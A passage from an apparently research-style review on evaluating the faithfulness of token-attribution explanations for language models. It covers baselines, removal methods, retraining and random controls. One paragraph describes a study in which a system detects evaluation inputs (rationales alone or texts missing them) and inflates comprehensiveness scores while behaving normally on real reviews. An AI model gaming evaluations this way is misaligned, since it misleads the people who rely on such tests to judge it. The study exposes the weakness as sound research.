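The first is fine-tuning, which determines how a model responds to a text made only of mask tokens. A model fine-tuned on positive and negative reviews may be nearly undecided on such a text, while BERTAgent's output for it was clearly above zero. Both models share RoBERTa's pretraining, so that pretraining alone cannot show how either will respond.

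The studies also differ in how they rank words and measure effects. Enguehard follows Sanyal and Ren, who measure the fall in the probability of the predicted class. Aghababaei and colleagues rank words by the absolute size of their scores and count any change in the output, up or down, as an effect. Ranking by absolute size treats a word that counts strongly against the prediction as just as important as one that strongly supports it, and a baseline that shifts scores up or down changes the ranking.

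Bastings and colleagues show that the choice between logits and probabilities also matters. When a classifier is nearly certain, its probability hardly changes, so the gradient is close to zero. With probabilities, nearly all of the score can therefore come from the short part of the path where the classifier is unsure, and the inputs there are mixtures of words and baseline with no clear meaning.

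A baseline that suits Integrated Gradients may not suit other methods. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME worked better on BERT with the unknown token than with the mask token in almost every setting. They suggest this is because fine-tuning included the unknown token but not the mask token.

### Decoder models

For models without a mask token, such as GPT-2, Enguehard recommends padding, as do Sinha Roy and Kundu, who also suggest zeros. Neither paper tested these suggestions.

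*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) is a recent example, applied to models that take images and text. Its baseline keeps the chat template and special tokens, replaces the user's words with padding or an end-of-text token, and replaces the image with a black one. Keeping the template is sensible because it leaves the attention sink at the start of the prompt unchanged. But the method uses only 8 integration steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. It also converts the scores to absolute shares, which no longer add up to the change in output.

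There is some evidence that Integrated Gradients works in decoders. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language and vision-language models, found it more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input. The paper gives masked or zero embeddings as example baselines. Liu and colleagues avoid choosing a baseline by taking gradients only at the real input. Two of their three methods outperformed established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

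A zero baseline may be hard to use accurately with some decoders. Llama models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before attention, so halving the embeddings changes the input to the first attention layer very little, and most of the change along the path happens near zero. Evenly spaced steps put few points there, so the sum of the gradients may approximate the integral poorly.

### A model with a trained baseline

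*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* trains Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model for which the mask token is a natural baseline. The model learned to write by restoring masked text. Training drew a masking rate between 0 and 100% for each block of text, so the model has seen blocks with almost every word hidden. Its input attributions apply Integrated Gradients to logits, with the mask token as the baseline.

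This answers Enguehard's argument better than BERT does, because BERT's pretraining hid only about 15% of the words. The paper's claim that decoders trained only on next-token prediction have no such baseline also seems right, but it describes what those decoders learned and doesn't measure how badly their scores suffer.

The paper goes further and argues that the whole path from the mask token to the real word stays within the inputs the model was trained on. That holds for the two ends but not for the points between them. Training either masks a token or leaves it alone, so it never includes an embedding that is half "film" and half mask. The starting point can also be rare in training for long prompts. Each block gets its own masking rate, with a one in ten chance of a rate above 90%, so the chance that all the blocks in a five-block prompt have rates that high is one in 100,000.

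The paper defines input attribution as the change in a logit when the mask token replaces one input token, but it computes Integrated Gradients from an all-mask baseline, which divides the effect of masking every token at once among the tokens. In the example with "not" and "good", this gave 0.5 instead of 1. Steerling-8B was trained on texts with hidden words, so one more run with a given token masked would give that token's score as defined, without passing through any half-masked embeddings.

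## Do verdicts on explanations change with the removal method?

Tests such as comprehensiveness also need a removal method. Changing only the test's removal method can reverse which explanation scores better, and the risk is greatest in tests that remove most of the text.

### A test can favour its own removal method

Kim and colleagues tested input marginalization by replacing the removed words with words suggested by BERT, as the method itself does, and it scored better than padding and the unknown token. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison on BERT classifiers, added a second test that deletes the words, and included plain deletion as another way to compute scores. They used SST-2 film reviews and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators marked the important words. Like the original test, both tests stop after removing 20% of the tokens and report the area under the probability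 curve, where smaller is better.

| How the scores were computed | SST-2, test deletes | SST-2, test infills | e-SNLI, test deletes | e-SNLI, test infills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.333 |
| Padding token | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.324 |
| Unknown token | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.364 |
| Input marginalization | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.282 |

On both datasets, input marginalization ranked last when the test deleted words and first when it infilled them. Deletion ranked first when the test deleted words and last or second to last when it infilled them. When RoBERTa replaced BERT on SST-2, each method again ranked first in the test that removed words the same way.

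An example with invented numbers shows how the removal method can change the verdict. A classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. Deleting "stepping" from "stepping stone" lowers this to 0.40, and deleting "warm" lowers it to 0.60. BERT nearly always puts "stepping" back, so infilling that word only lowers the probability to 0.93, while infilling "warm" lowers it to 0.55. Deletion therefore ranks "stepping" first, and infilling ranks "warm" first. If a test deletes the top-ranked word, the probability falls to 0.40 for deletion's ranking and 0.60 for infilling's. If the test infills that word instead, the probability falls to 0.93 and 0.55. A larger fall counts as a better score, so each ranking scores better on the test that uses its own removal method, even though both calculations are correct.

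When leave-one-out removes words the same way as the test, no other method can do better on the first word removed. With deletion, for example, leave-one-out gives the highest score to the word whose deletion lowers the probability most, and the test deletes that word first. This advantage isn't guaranteed at later steps, because the effect of removing a word depends on which words are already gone. But SST-2 texts average about 20 tokens, so removing 20% takes only about four steps, and the first strongly affects the result.

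Pham and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same bias in principle, although they didn't measure it there. Papers still rely on a single removal method. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces the top-ranked tokens with whitespace characters and reports that its method ranks first or second on all the models and datasets tested. The result may well hold with other replacements, but a test with whitespace alone can't show that.

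### What retraining fixes

When Pham and colleagues ran the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues, the choice of removal method mattered much less. When the top 30% of words in SST-2 were deleted, the retrained classifiers reached 67.9% accuracy with deletion's ranking and 66.5% with input marginalization's. When BERT's words replaced them instead, the classifiers reached 67.6% and 67.7%. When randomly chosen words were removed, accuracy stayed at about 85% with either removal method. Both rankings clearly found words that matter, and the removal method no longer determined which ranking did better.

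This is to be expected, since the new classifiers were trained on texts with gaps and learned to handle them. But retraining creates three other problems.

First, redundant words can make a correct explanation look poor. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, use the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a classifier relies on "great", a correct explanation will name that word. But after "great" is masked, a new classifier can learn the same label from "liked", so accuracy stays high, as if "great" had not mattered. They therefore recompute the scores after each round of masking and retraining, so that "liked" scores high in the next round and is masked too. On Hooker and colleagues' 16-input artificial problem, this recursive version matched the ideal removal order, while the ordinary version did worse. On a dataset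 of long medical texts, only the recursive version showed that gradient scores were better than random ones.

Secondly, the pattern of gaps can reveal the label. If an explanation method highlights the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, a new classifier can tell the masked reviews apart by the position of the mask token alone. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows with images that the shape of the removed region alone can leak the class. The leak raises accuracy, so the explanation looks less faithful than it is. The paper proposes filling the gaps with noisy averages of neighbouring pixels, but *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that this only works for images. For text, every choice seems to leak something. Madsen and colleagues use mask tokens because deletion changes the length, which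 can itself carry information, but mask tokens show exactly where the missing words were.

Finally, as Hase and colleagues pointed out, the new classifier is a different model from the original. Hooker and colleagues accept this but argue that if accuracy falls well below the result for random removal, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the inputs may have been either useless or redundant.

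Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues built 540 altered image datasets and trained five classifiers on each. Madsen and colleagues could fine-tune RoBERTa repeatedly but expected the test to be difficult with large language models. Studies of decoder models therefore usually have to use the model without retraining it.

### One rationale, two verdicts

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much the removal method changes the verdict for unmodified decoder models. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the oldest being GPT-2, on four English tasks: SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI and AG News. For 500 texts per task, they ranked the tokens by attention weight or by gradient and took the top 20% as the rationale.

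They removed the other 80% in two ways, by deletion and by what they call retrieval infill. Retrieval infill replaces each token with one drawn from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that suggest a label. Despite the name, this is random-token replacement, because the new tokens aren't chosen to fit their positions.

To score a rationale, they compute the share of the model's confidence that it retains:

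retention = (f(rationale) − f(empty)) / (f(x) − f(empty))

f(empty) is the model's confidence when the prompt contains no text to classify. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty input 0.50. The rationale is {gorgeous, seductive}. Deleting the other words leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72, so the rationale retains 79% of the full text's gain over the empty input (0.22 / 0.28). Retrieval infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, so the same rationale retains only 39% (0.11 / 0.28).

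Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the rationale. The rationale's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats. In the example, the win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with retrieval infill. They call a win rate above 60% faithful, 55% to 60% weakly faithful, 50% to 55% near random, and anything lower worse than random.

The table gives the win rates for attention, in percent, with deletion first and retrieval infill second.

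| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
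| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

In 5 of the 28 cells, changing the removal method moves the win rate across the 55% line. By the figures in the table, the count would be 3 with the line at 50% and 6 with it at 60%.

The most extreme case is Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention's win rate falls from 86.4% under deletion to 42.6% under retrieval infill. The gradient method's win rate barely changes, from 83.7% to 83.4%, so attention is slightly ahead under deletion but far behind under infill. Since the gradient method still scores well under infill, the infilled texts can't simply have been too damaged for the model to use. The problem must lie in how the inserted words interact with the tokens that attention selects.

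Most of the other gaps are much smaller. On the three tasks with shorter texts, deletion gives the higher win rate in 14 of 21 model-task pairs. Its median advantage over all 21 is 1.7 points, and the mean is 4.6, or 2.7 without the Llama 3.2 case. On the long IMDB reviews, retrieval infill gives the higher win rate for four of the seven models, including both Llama models, which gain more than 20 points. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while retrieval infill keeps its length. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the other three models still score higher with deletion.

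Across both attribution methods, the explanation did worse than random tokens in 18 of the 56 deletion results, scoring below 50%. Fourteen of these 18 are gradient explanations. In four short reviews, for example, Llama 3.1's gradients picked out "a" or "uses" over the adjectives, and the rationale never beat a random set. But half of the 18 results are between 45% and 50%, close to what a useless explanation would get, and only a few are low enough to suggest that the explanation is misleading.

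Filler tokens changed the results far more. On 100 SST-2 texts with GPT-2, attention's win rate was 59.8% with deletion, 12.9% with the unknown token and 13.4% with the padding token. The unknown-token and padding-token runs were probably the same experiment, since both tokens are usually the end-of-text token in GPT-2.

If the filler simply damaged every input, the win rate should stay near 50%, because the random sets come with the same filler. Ties might explain the 13% win rate. A rationale wins only if it retains strictly more than the random set, so it would lose every comparison if the model gave the same output whatever tokens remained. Basu and Chakraborty do describe the outputs as degenerate. If ties are the cause, the test has broken down and the result is not evidence that attention is worse than random.

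Other choices change the win rate as much as the removal method does. When Basu and Chakraborty worded the SST-2 prompt for GPT-2 in five ways, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 labelled only 31% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, so those explanations are for predictions about as accurate as random guesses among three labels. For French reviews, they report a win rate of 15.8% for GPT-2's attention in one table and 49.0% in another, both with the top 20% of tokens. Something else in the set-up, perhaps the sample or the prompt, must have differed.

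### A ranking that mostly survived

Liu and colleagues got a more reassuring result from a similar check. They compared their three gradient-based methods, called Jacobian Scopes, with Integrated Gradients and input times gradient on six decoder models. They tested all five methods first with zero vectors and then with visible padding tokens. The three scopes measure how strongly each token affects the score of the target word (Semantic), the whole distribution over next words (Fisher) or the model's confidence (Temperature).

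On the Llama and Qwen models, the scopes kept their position relative to the other two methods. For example, with Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, the Fisher scope led input times gradient by 1.32 to 1.28 with zeros and by 1.69 to 1.61 with padding. Liu and colleagues conclude that their main result is robust, and under padding a scope was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

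The Gemma results in the paper's appendix are less clear-cut. Like the earlier table for random tokens, the Gemma table reports the combined fall in log-probability, so larger numbers are better.

| Method | Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA, zeros | Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA, padding | Gemma 3 4B, translation, zeros | Gemma 3 4B, translation, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
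| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.64 | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.66 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.67 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

In the 1B model, zeros separate Integrated Gradients sharply from the other four methods, whereas padding puts all five within 0.01 of each other. In the 4B model on translation, switching from zeros to padding moves Temperature Scope from worst of the five to best, and Integrated Gradients loses a statistically very clear lead. One possible reason is that Integrated Gradients used a baseline of zeros here, which matched the test with zeros. But this is at most part of the explanation, because the same match didn't help it much in the other models.

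### Why sufficiency is more exposed

Liu and colleagues removed at most 20% of the tokens, while Basu and Chakraborty removed 80%. This may explain much of the difference between their results, although they also used different models, tasks and pairs of removal methods.

For a 20-token review with a four-token rationale, comprehensiveness removes the four rationale tokens and keeps the other 16, so the model reads nearly the same text whether the four are deleted or replaced with padding. Sufficiency keeps the four and removes the 16. Deletion then leaves a four-token fragment, while retrieval infill puts 16 unrelated tokens around the four, so most of what the model reads comes from the infill and not from the review.

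Accuracy falls as more tokens are deleted. On MultiRC, deleting one token lowered the accuracy of Pham and colleagues' classifier by 1.1 points, while deleting about half of the tokens lowered it by 17.9. Comprehensiveness has the same weakness when the rationale is large, as in ERASER's setting that uses the top 50% of tokens as the rationale. So do insertion tests, such as the one Yuan and colleagues run, which starts from a fully altered input and restores the highest-scoring tokens first.

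Even a small removal can cause problems. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) trained a second BERT model to recognise whether an input was a full text, a rationale on its own or a text with its rationale removed, and combined it with an ordinary classifier. The combined system gave the classifier's usual answer on full texts, but its confidence was full on a rationale alone and zero on a text without its rationale.

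On film reviews, F1 on full texts stayed at 92.4, but average comprehensiveness rose by 0.59, even though the rationales covered only 10% of the tokens. Comprehensiveness for randomly chosen rationales rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved with the unmodified classifier. Nobody would deploy such a system in good faith, but it shows that a model can get almost any comprehensiveness score without behaving differently on any real review.

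### Is agreement between two removal methods good evidence?

Basu and Chakraborty recommend running every test with at least two removal methods. They regard the evidence as strong if the results agree, and treat the gap as a measure of uncertainty if the results disagree. The advice about disagreement seems sound, because neither number should be treated as conclusive when the same explanations have win rates of 86.4% and 42.6%.

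Agreement between removal methods is harder to interpret. Basu and Chakraborty support their rule with cases where they think the right answer is known. For the four reviews in which gradients picked "a" or "uses", both methods gave a win rate of 0%. For Llama 3.1's gradients on e-SNLI and Qwen's attention on IMDB, both gave high win rates. But the only reason to call those two explanations faithful is their high win rates, so these cases can't validate the win rate. The negative cases are better evidence, but there are only four, and using them requires assuming that the model didn't rely on "a", which is very likely true but is a judgement about what looks plausible.

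Two removal methods can also agree because they share a flaw. Zero vectors and padding tokens both keep the length of the text and fill each gap with something meaningless. Deletion and retrieval infill both leave text that isn't a sentence. An explanation that highlighted the punctuation between two sentences might beat random tokens under both, only because the model needs the punctuation to process a fragment. Agreement is more convincing when the two methods would go wrong in different ways, as with deletion and the fluent rewriting that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compared on Gemma.

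A more direct approach is to run the test on explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) do this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* for explanations that models write in words. They measure diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a test scores a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. Random guessing would give 50%. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they change one copy of a model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies then answer "no", but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first. All seven tests they examined often failed to beat chance.

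For token scores, Bastings and colleagues use planted shortcuts for the same purpose. Madsen and colleagues consider this the most valid existing approach but warn that a model may behave very differently on texts without planted tokens. Success on planted shortcuts may therefore not carry over to ordinary reviews.

### What random controls add

A large fall in confidence may only mean that the removal method is destructive. Comparing it with the fall from removing the same number of random tokens accounts for the damage that any removal would do. Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this by removing whole steps from models' written reasoning. In 120 settings, they compared raw comprehensiveness (the fall in confidence), with a threshold of 0.5, against the win rate over random steps. The win rate is how often removing the highlighted steps lowered confidence more than removing random ones. The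 two measures gave different verdicts in 53 settings, and in 49 of these only raw comprehensiveness was positive. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on sentiment classification, comprehensiveness was 0.86 but the win rate was 20%.

Random controls can also change the verdict on whole families of methods. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiments on three image datasets, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random ranking.

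A random set has as many tokens as the rationale, but they are usually scattered, whereas attribution methods may pick neighbouring words. If scattered gaps harm a text more, the comparison still mixes the quality of the explanation with the pattern of the gaps. Lan and colleagues instead remove tokens in two orders, most influential first and least influential first. Damage common to both orders largely cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, although the pattern of gaps may still differ between them.

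A comparison must also remove the same amount of text for each explanation method, which is easy to overlook when tokens are removed at random. In the tests that Huang and Chan examined, each token's chance of staying in the text equals its attribution score, so a method with an average score of 0.6 keeps, on average, twice as many tokens as one with an average of 0.3. The first method can look better at sufficiency just because the model sees more of the text.

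Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average reaches a fixed target. For example, two tokens with scores of 0.81 and 0.25 have an average of 0.53. If the target is 0.7, taking square roots gives 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. With the amounts equalised, no method dominated on sufficiency for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

### What an empty input adds

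Running a model on an empty input shows how much of its answer it would have given without any text. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. For the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one.", annotators highlighted nothing, so the rationale is empty. The classifier predicts "no attack" for both the full comment and an empty text, and its confidence is only 0.029 lower for the empty text. By the usual measure, the empty rationale is therefore almost perfectly sufficient.

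Carton and colleagues therefore rescale sufficiency so that an empty rationale scores 0 and the full text scores 1. Their formula is the same as the retention that Basu and Chakraborty use, except that it limits the result to that range. They rescale comprehensiveness by the same difference between the full and the empty text. In a fact-checking dataset, removing the human rationale lowered confidence more for refuted claims than for supported ones. This gap disappeared after rescaling, so it probably reflected the classifier's default answer. Similar gaps between the classes remained on film reviews and MultiRC, and a default answer can't explain those.

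The rescaled retention becomes unstable when the text hardly changes the model's confidence. If the full text gives 0.52, the empty input 0.50 and the rationale 0.56, the retention is 0.06 / 0.02, or 300%. Basu and Chakraborty avoid this by reporting mainly the win rate. Within a single removal method, the model's confidence on the empty input doesn't affect whether the rationale beats a random set, as long as the model is more confident with the text than without it. If it is less confident, the denominator is negative and the comparison reverses, so the set that keeps more confidence loses. This can happen when a model leans towards one label by default and the text makes it less sure. Such texts are better reported separately.

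The empty input is especially useful for large language models, which may answer from their training rather than from the prompt, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warn. If the bare prompt already produces the same answer with similar confidence, an unchanged answer is weak evidence about the explanation. But emptying the input also requires a removal method. The result can be a prompt with nothing in it, a row of mask tokens or a sequence of zero vectors, and a model may give a different answer to each. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by retraining their classifiers on fully masked texts, so the remaining accuracy comes from things like unequal class sizes. For a model that nobody can retrain, the choice of empty input directly affects the rescaled score, so a report of that score has to state which one was used.
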